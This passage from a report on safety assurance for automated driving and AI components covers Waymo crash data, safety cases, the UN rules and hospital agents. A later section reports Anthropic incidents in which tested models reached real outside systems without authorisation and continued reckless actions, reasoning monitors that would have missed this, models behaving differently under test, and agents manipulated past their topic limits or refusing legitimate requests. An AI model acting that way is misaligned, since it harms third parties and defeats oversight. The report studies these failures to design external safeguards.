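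The reductions vary by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, and they had 7 crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. They had 88 rear-end collisions instead of 169, a reduction of only 48 percent, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash that was significantly more common than with human drivers.

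Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the federal crash reports for driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This judgement was needed because companies had to report even trivial contacts until June 2025, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. In about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, so a smaller share of Waymo's crashes caused injury than of human drivers' crashes.

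In two-vehicle rear-end collisions, Waymo's car hit the car ahead in 2 cases and was hit from behind in 13. Its rate of hitting the car ahead was 91 percent lower than for human drivers. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

### Is the comparison fair?

Streetsblog (2026) objects that human drivers are far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it uses the comparison with the average to measure how its cars change safety on the roads as they are. It adds that calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records.

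Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall, and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars with modern driver aids. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although the people driving them can still be drunk or distracted.

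Police records miss an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo (2026) says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, but 841 is its central estimate of the number of injury crashes avoided, and that estimate would be about 510 without the adjustment. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons don't use the adjustment.

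Location matters more. Waymo weights the human crash rate by the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, so its benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its San Francisco cars show a 90 percent reduction against the San Francisco benchmark, but would show 66 percent against the Phoenix one. Local weighting is the right choice, but the available mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

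Many driverless cars are also empty, so fewer people can get hurt. This explains some of the benefit but not most of it. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If that proportion had been as high for the empty cars, the reduction in such crashes would have been about 66 percent instead of 75 percent.

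None of this can be extended to other companies because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes, crash rates are available only for operators that publish their mileage. That study compares the mix of crash types instead, which needs no mileage but can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

### After an update, or in a new city

A statistical bound strictly applies only to the system and conditions that produced the data, and a new city changes the conditions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below in San Francisco and 3 percent above in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes and is compatible with anything from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so it can't show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers there. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84 percent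 fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Atlanta shows how much driving it takes to establish safety in a new city. After 8.6 million miles there, Waymo's cars had been in about 7 injury crashes, compared with 56 expected for human drivers over the same distance. This is convincing evidence that they have fewer injury crashes. They had been in no serious-injury crashes, but the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta miles alone therefore do not establish that Waymo's serious-injury rate is lower than the human rate, though the company's record elsewhere makes this likely.

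Each software update raises the same problem again. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. If the company changed its software every month, each version would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with 64 for human drivers over the same distance, so a month is long enough to confirm a large advantage. But a version would have to drive for 16 months without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

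A bad update could also do harm before anyone noticed. If it doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about five in the first week instead of two or three, and that difference could easily be chance. After a month it would have 23 instead of 11, which would probably stand out, but about a dozen extra crashes would already have happened.

Adding up miles from many versions therefore assumes that the new version is no worse than the old ones. Teoh and colleagues find some support for this, since earlier studies of Waymo and its predecessor at Google also found crash rates 55 and 64 percent below human drivers'. They see this as a sign that the company has maintained safety while its technology and service area changed, but warn that the results may not apply to future locations. A run of good versions is mainly evidence about how the company tests and releases its software.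 It can justify more initial confidence in the next version, as conservative Bayesian inference allows, but it can't replace checking what changed. Waymo uses a safety case prepared before release to decide whether a version is ready, and uses the crash statistics afterwards to check that process.

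## How is the evidence argued, and kept valid after release?

Requirements, test results, proofs and road mileage each address only part of whether a system is safe. A safety case joins them in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators of nuclear plants, air traffic control and medical devices already require safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the diagram that engineers often use to present a safety case. It has a claim at the top and a strategy that explains how smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. The diagram also shows the context in which each claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

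### One branch of the lane-centring argument

The table gives one branch of a possible safety case for the lane-centring car. The limits come from Shahbeigi and colleagues, and the evidence is illustrative.

| Element | Content | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car leaves its safe area less than once in 100 million hours | Depends on everything below |
| Context | The ODD: a US highway with lines on both sides | The ODD may omit a condition, such as tar strips |
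| Strategy | Argue separately about perception, the controller and the steering | One cause may affect several parts |
| Smaller claim | Perception is almost never more than 0.66 m off for more than 143 frames in a row | The limit is safe only if the controller responds gently to large errors |
| Evidence 1 | 1,000 hours of labelled driving without a longer error | Far too few hours |
| Evidence 2 | A check that rejects pairs of lines the wrong distance apart | Misses errors that shift both lines equally |

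The labelled driving data shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that long errors occur less than once in about 333 hours. Perception's share of the safety target allows one in about 210 million hours, a rate about 640,000 times lower. For the spacing check to close this gap by itself, it would have to catch all but one in 640,000 long errors, and the car would have to respond safely every time it caught one.

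The team could test the check by inserting 1.9 million artificial errors in simulation and confirming that it catches them all. This is feasible, but the result applies to the road only if the artificial errors resemble real ones. If the simulator always moves one line at a time, the check will catch every error because the test never includes the kind it can't detect. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on how the team generated the errors than on the 1,000 hours of driving.

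### AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's process for learned components, describes how to build a safety argument during development. It has 17 activities in six stages.

| Stage | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, independent of any learning technology |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, and a check that they serve the system's safety |
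| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; separate development, internal test and verification data |
| 4. Learning | A trained model and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on inputs that were not in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | The integrated component and results from testing the integration |

In each stage, the team also fills in a template argument with its own evidence. Together, the six arguments make up the component's safety case. After a failure in one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one, for example to collect more data or reconsider a requirement.

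Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a stop-sign detector. In stage 1, the detector must meet the limits on missed and misplaced signs from Hawkins's contract and have less than a 1 percent chance of reporting a false sign in any frame. Stage 2 replaces these three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must also hold in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

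Paterson and colleagues state that the team must show that this threshold satisfies the three original requirements, which isn't automatic. For example, a detector that finds 90 percent of signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, but it fails the requirement to find a sign in 95 percent of frames. To catch such mistakes, AMLAS suggests having experts review the requirements, or simulating a system that only just meets them to see whether it is safe.

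The limit on false signs also shows why integration needs its own argument. At 30 frames a second, a limit of 1 percent per frame allows a false sign about every three seconds. That rate is acceptable only if false signs rarely persist and the planner waits for several detections before braking. AMLAS therefore divides its top claim into a development branch and a deployment branch. For the lane-centring car, the deployment branch would need evidence that the detector works equally well with the car's own camera and computer, and that the tracker and controller can handle its remaining errors.

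AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements allocated to it are right. Hawkins and colleagues place the argument for that assumption in the safety case for the whole system. If the error limit set for a lane detector were wrong, a team could complete all six AMLAS stages and the car would still be unsafe. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on AI that complements the older standards for faults and functional insufficiencies.

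### Can a safety case mislead its writers?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe after more than 30 years of service.

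The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, has a much less serious flaw of this kind. It counts one requirement as met although the result exceeds the written limit. Outsiders can find the discrepancy because Borg and colleagues published both numbers.

Supporters of safety cases reply that people should be made to look for counterevidence. A company can pay independent reviewers to attack the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method also has engineers record known objections, called defeaters, in the argument. For the lane-centring car, one defeater would be "Tar strips can look like lane lines", and the claim it casts doubt on would stay open until the team had dealt with the objection. Recording defeaters works well for objections that somebody has raised, but it can't uncover the ones nobody has raised.

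Another criticism is that a diagram doesn't show how confident anyone should be in its top claim. If a claim depends on five others, and the team is 95 percent confident in each, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent if they are independent, and could be as low as 75 percent if they are not. A reader who sees five well-supported boxes may not realise this. Researchers have proposed formulas for combining confidence across an argument, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found that these can give implausible results. It seems more sensible to calculate confidence where there are data, as with the 1,000 hours of driving, and to explain the other judgements in words. A prescriptive checklist would not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to judge whether passing it makes the car safe.

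### The UN rules for road vehicles

Safety cases are about to become a legal requirement for automated cars in many countries. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two sets of rules with the same technical basis. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and the UK. One country's authority approves a vehicle before sale, and the other countries applying the regulation accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

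Regulation 185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation enters into force when that period ends unless more than a fifth of the agreement's 62 members (at least 13) object. News reports disagree about the date. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives roughly one month after the vote.

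Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, describes the main duties:

- **Operational design domain:** The manufacturer describes the roads, places, weather, light and traffic for which it designed the system.
- **Safety case:** Claims, arguments and evidence must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **Safety management:** The company runs a process that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits.
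- **Credible tests:** The evidence combines simulation, track tests and real roads, and the manufacturer must understand the simulator's limits.
- **Monitoring in service:** The manufacturer investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses them to update its hazard analysis.

The vehicle must also record safety-related data. None of these requirements would apply to the lane-centring car if a driver has to supervise it, because the rules cover only systems that perform the whole driving task. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026), Antonio Avenoso of the European Transport Safety Council objects that supervised systems are becoming much more capable without a matching change in how Europe monitors their safety.

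Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed clarification that would have manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One company might compare crash rates over a million miles, while another compares reactions in individual scenarios. A car that handles most traffic very well but makes a dangerous mistake in one rare situation could pass the first comparison and fail the second.

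This flexibility lets the rules cover many designs, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the assessor's skill. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a UK paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement.

National rules still differ. China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule specifically covers the safety of automated driving. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027.

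### Aviation

Aviation authorities have not yet settled their rules for learned components. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and components that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

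On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper for a ten-week consultation. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and begins to address advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that an authority ask an applicant how it chose and labelled the data, whether the validation evidence includes abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines or the incoming data change. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic. That question would have been useful before the Tempe crash, where a safety operator was expected to supervise the automated car.

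The industry standard that would give engineers a detailed method, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is apparently still unpublished. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

### The public road as part of the test

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's first approval rules for automated driving systems. Eriksson argues that approval no longer settles whether a system is safe. The rules restrict where the system may drive, require scenario tests of its overall behaviour, and then rely on road tests and surveillance after sale. He concludes that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes members of the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

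The description is fair, but no approval process could avoid the problem entirely, because developers can't drive enough miles before release to establish a low death rate, as Kalra and Paddock showed. Regulators can still limit how many people a new system puts at risk while the evidence is weak, and require companies to publish what they find. The case for both measures is stronger because people who walk or cycle near the cars have not agreed to take part.

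Staged release is the main way to limit the risk. Suppose a fleet drives 17 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in early 2026, and an update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous event per 100,000 miles. Suppose also that the company needs a week after the first event to find the cause and withdraw the update.

| Share of the fleet with the update | Time for a 95% chance of at least one event | Expected further events during the week |
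|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53 days | 0.4 |
| 10% | 5 days | 4 |
| 100% | 13 hours | 40 |

A small first stage greatly reduces how many events follow the first one before the company can act, though it doesn't prevent the first. Faults also take longer to appear in a small stage. At 1 percent of the fleet, this fault could easily stay hidden for a month, so a company that moved to the next stage after two weeks would probably not have seen it. The first stage should also include the conditions most likely to cause trouble, since two months in Phoenix provide no evidence about snow.

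### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car moving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and early December, with video from its bus cameras.

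In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,067 cars, all of which had received a software update by 17 November. The district had reported five of the violations in November, after Waymo told it that software changes had addressed the problem, and it reported more after the recall. Evidence from the district's cameras therefore showed that the first repair was incomplete. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

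None of the reported violations injured anyone, so they did not appear in the injury statistics, which showed Waymo's cars doing far better than human drivers. A safety case that relied on crash rates alone would have looked as strong as before. A more detailed case would include a claim such as "the car stops for school buses and stays stopped", and each video of a violation would be evidence against that claim. Engineers could then trace the failure to perception, the planner or the rule for moving off again.

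Regulators want manufacturers to watch for warning signs as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that tested two such indicators on recordings of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. But it would probably not flag a car that passes a stopped bus on a clear road. Manufacturers also need indicators for broken traffic rules, and these need information from outside the car's own perception, because the car's log may show nothing unusual if it fails to recognise the bus's signals.

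The 19 violations also don't give a failure rate, because calculating one requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. To show with 95 percent confidence that a repaired car fails fewer than one time in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. It can stage many of these on a closed track, with different buses, lighting and positions. Collecting them in ordinary traffic could take much longer. Cars running an update released in June might drive tens of millions of miles before most schools reopened, and those miles would provide hardly any evidence about how the cars handle school buses.

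### Renewing the evidence after retraining

Suppose the lane-centring team finds that tar strips mislead its detector, adds images of them to the training data and retrains the network. Retraining can change every parameter, so the detector may behave differently even on roads without tar strips. The team then has to decide which evidence in the safety case still applies.

| Evidence | After retraining |
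|---|---|
| ODD and hazard analysis | Add tar strips, then look for similar omissions |
| Error limits for the detector | Keep, if the tracker, controller and car are unchanged |
| Component test results | Repeat in every situation |
| Error rates used in simulations and proofs | Measure again |
| Proof that the car tolerates errors up to a limit | Keep, but check that the new detector stays within the limit |
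| Novelty detector that uses the network's internal responses | Set its thresholds again |
| Monitor that uses a separate sensor | Keep, but test it again in the whole car |
| Miles driven with the old version | Use only as support for initial confidence in the new one |

A new version with a better average score may still be unsafe. Suppose the old detector misses 500 of 10,000 lane lines and the new one misses 480. The new one may have fixed 120 errors and introduced 100 others. The team should examine those 100 individually, especially if they come from the same stretch of road or persist for many frames. It also needs new recordings of tar strips for the final test, since the images that revealed the problem are now in the training data.

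Repeating all this for every update is expensive, and an authority that reviewed each one in full could delay urgent repairs. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval is poorly suited to vehicles whose software changes continuously. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that UN regulators assess how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, instead of approving each new model separately. This would make frequent updates practical, but a well-run process can still produce a bad version. Authorities that adopt the idea should at least require the comparison between old and new versions, and have the power to stop a release.

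According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission has also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The plan would have to cover more than restoring the previous software. If the team withdraws the retrained lane detector because of a new fault, the old version will again mistake tar strips for lane lines, so the cars may have to avoid roads with tar strips until a third version is ready.

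## Does the method work for general-purpose models used as components?

Developers train a lane detector for a single job. Many newer components start instead from a general-purpose model, usually a large language model. Such a model learns from huge collections of text, and often images, and can answer questions, summarise records or write programs. An agent is a language model that operates software tools, such as a database or an ordering system, over several steps. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", directly into a robot's movements.

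The team that builds a general-purpose model into a product usually didn't train the model, so they can't use a component ODD to choose the training data. They can still attempt the other steps. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to draft orders for potassium, which doctors give to patients who have too little in their blood, but which can stop the heart if a patient gets too much. The agent looks up the latest laboratory result and drafts an order, an ordinary program checks the dose, and a clinician signs the order.

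### Bounding the use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes writing ODDs for general-purpose models. She argues that nobody can assess a model's safety for every conceivable task, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general. A team should therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately. Her categories include the application, the people involved, and the routes by which data enter and outputs leave. An ODD for the potassium agent might look like this.

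| Part | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Drafting potassium orders for adult inpatients | Diagnosis, advice, any other drug |
| Users | Ward clinicians who have logged in | Patients and visitors |
| Data | Laboratory results and current drugs in the hospital record | Web pages, email, uploaded files |
| Tools | Read one patient's record, save a draft | Submit an order, change a record |

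Utah, for example, agreed in January 2026 to let an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the agent may renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the agent to 191 common drugs and excluded all injectables. It is harder to decide which data sources the agent should use. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, without which the agent may not learn of a condition that the patient forgets to mention.

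Instructing the model isn't enough to enforce an ODD like this. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote the permitted and forbidden topics into the instructions of 21 single-purpose agents, then asked the agents unrelated exam questions, some plainly and some disguised as requests on the permitted topic. In English, agents built on three large open models failed to refuse 12 percent of the plain questions and 83 percent of the disguised ones. (The paper's text gives 71 percent for the disguised questions, but that is the difference between the two rates in its table.) Agents built on another model failed to refuse only 24 percent of the disguised questions, but they also refused 27 percent of legitimate requests.

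These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the hospital doesn't have to depend on that to control its most dangerous hazard. If the agent has no tool for ordering other drugs, it can't order them, whatever a user types. It could still give bad advice about them in conversation, so the designer might remove free conversation too.

### A false description of the environment

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In all four, models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

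The tests were designed on the assumption that they were isolated, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. They were not isolated, so neither protection was in place.

The models did not reliably correct the description themselves. One model kept describing the environment as simulated in its written reasoning, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Another recognized that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. A third eventually concluded that the systems were real and stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued.

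In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and judged them to be closer to operational failures. It found the fourth in August. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that some of their actions were reckless. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

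Whichever explanation matters more, a team should use a check outside the model to confirm that the test environment is isolated. A small program could try to reach an outside address from there before and during each test, and end the test if it connects. A hospital could make a similar mistake by connecting the potassium agent to the live ordering system while the agent's instructions describe that system as a training copy.

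### Typical and dependable performance

Most benchmark scores for general-purpose models measure how often a single answer is right. A component has to be right each time, including when a user rewords the request. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. From six attempts at each question, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 times in total.

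The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but the chance of 16 right answers averaged only 86 percent. The table shows results for four of the 18.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
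| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking again or taking a majority vote would therefore remove few of these errors, just as averaging over frames doesn't help a detector that misses a faded sign in every frame.

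A second model may not help either, because both models may fail on the same wording. In one group of four versions of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. Testing only one wording is also risky. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. A test of one version chosen at random would miss such a failure three times out of four.

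These percentages aren't failure rates for real use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The potassium team can still measure its own system the same way. It could require the draft for every patient in the test set to be correct in each of ten runs and with each of five wordings. A refusal has to count as a failure, since it could leave a patient without an order. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of attempts at Kelly and colleagues' questions, which were harmless.

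The pattern of errors also matters for robots. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason improved perception much less than arithmetic.

### Limits outside the model

Engineers can limit a component without understanding how it works. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, lists ordinary limits such as typed tool interfaces, explicit budgets, independent checks and the ability to undo changes.

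With a typed output, the agent fills in the fields of a fixed form instead of writing a sentence about potassium, and a program rejects anything that doesn't fit. The form can set the drug and the unit in advance so that the agent can't get them wrong, but the other values may still be wrong. *User Beware*, a case series on doses for patients with kidney impairment, explains that language models produce a dose by predicting text rather than calculating, and can give different answers to the same question. The hospital should therefore have an ordinary program calculate the dose from the laboratory result.

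The hospital could limit the agent's access to the record that the clinician has open, which would prevent it from reading the wrong patient's record or entering orders in it. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes CareConnect, a clinic's administrative agent with similar restrictions. Fixed rules filter requests before they reach the model, and the system separates looking up information from changing the database.

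The clinician should be asked to confirm just before the irreversible step, since a draft can be deleted but a potassium infusion can't be undone. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) points out that the value of a check depends on whether it can prevent, redirect or reverse the action. A warning that arrives an hour after the infusion does none of these. The clinician is also a weak safeguard if nearly every draft is right, for the same reason that the operator in Tempe was. The confirmation screen should at least show the laboratory result directly from the record, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary to check its work.

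A robot's designer can cap its speed and force and add a fallback such as a controlled stop. If an arm moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second and stops within 0.2 seconds of touching someone, it travels at most 5 centimetres after contact. But an arm within these limits can still pour bleach into a drinking cup. Catching that error requires checking what the robot is about to do, and a model that maps images directly to movements provides no intermediate plan to check. This is a practical reason to put a structured world model between perception and action, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends.

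### A dose check, with numbers

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides data for the potassium example. Ghafouri copied correct runs of agents working with simulated health records and inserted one error into each copy, making 416 faulty runs. She compared a rule-based checker with six language models that were given the whole run.

| Inserted error | Cases | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of models |
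|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
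| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of models caught 97 percent of the errors. One or the other caught every error in the first seven rows, so all the misses must be misreported values. The combination missed about one in five of those.

If the potassium agent drafts 200 orders a day and 1 percent contain an error, one error gets past both checks about every 17 days, assuming the same mix of errors as in the experiment. If the errors are all misreported values, one gets past every two or three days. A better design removes misreported values by copying the result from the record into the order. The typed form already removes wrong units and wrong drug codes. The remaining errors are those in the first five rows, where the rules caught all 236 without a language model.

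Even so, 236 successes only show that the rules miss fewer than 1.3 percent of such errors, at 95 percent confidence. If 1 percent of drafts contain an error and the hospital wants at most one order in a million to get past the rules with an error, the rules can miss at most one error in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 inserted errors with none missed. A program could generate that many, but they would have to resemble the agent's real errors. In Ghafouri's experiment, every wrong dose was off by a factor of ten, and 32 of the 34 correct medication orders came from a script, not an agent.

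The experiment also can't show how often the rules reject a good order, because Ghafouri used only runs that had passed them. The language models do raise false alarms, and if 1 percent of runs were faulty, three quarters of the best model's warnings would be false. One model tuned for medicine missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

A checker's performance depends as much on what it is given as on which checker is used. When the models were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from runs whose errors left the answer unchanged. Adding the agent's reasoning to the full record made them worse at spotting misreported values. Anthropic similarly found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious of the incidents, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. A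 checker should therefore compare the proposed action with the record and give little weight to the component's explanation.

### Testing the whole application

Test results for complete medical applications depend heavily on how success is defined. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) compared a language-model system with a clinician's review of 277 patients. The system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of them, and also proposed a fully correct response in 71 of those cases, or 34 percent of the 206. It also flagged 12 of the other 71 patients, who had no such problem. These results could justify using the system to choose which patients a pharmacist should review, but not letting it change prescriptions.

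If a person will work with the system, the test has to include that person. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports a test in which pharmacists reviewed 91 scenarios with prescribing errors. Pharmacists using the model were 61 percent accurate, the best of the three arrangements tested. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists working alone.

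Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of Utah's pilot with real patients, the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, after which at least one of the two had approved 97 percent. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so their agreement doesn't show that the information was complete. After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

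In the first phase, a clinician authorises every request. In the second, the company will check a 10 percent sample. If 3 percent of recommendations remain doubtful, the sample from 10,000 renewals will contain about 30 of the 300 doubtful ones, and the other 270 will go out unchecked. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that doctors will review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. Finding no serious errors in that group would rule out only serious-error rates above 1.2 percent. CareConnect's developers tested it on 680 scenarios, and even a perfect score would still allow a failure rate of 0.4 percent.

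Language models are also harder to test because they may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and more test cases won't solve this. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their rate in a real environment could be much lower. Tests could also underestimate harmful behavior if a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test.

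Shadow mode avoids part of this problem. The potassium agent could draft orders for real patients while clinicians place their own without seeing the drafts, so its inputs would be the same as in service. But dangerous situations would still be rare, and staging them would make the inputs artificial again. This strengthens the case for limits that work regardless of what the model infers about its surroundings.

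### Is a narrow use enough?

Khlaaf holds that a general-purpose model can be assessed once someone defines its use. The example of the potassium agent supports this view because the agent's permitted actions fit in a short table, an ordinary program can check most of them, and the team can trace each limit to a hazard.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, are more doubtful, arguing that the possible failures of a language-model agent are open-ended, so nobody can list them at design time, and testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60 percent. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30 percent) than on safe content (68 percent).

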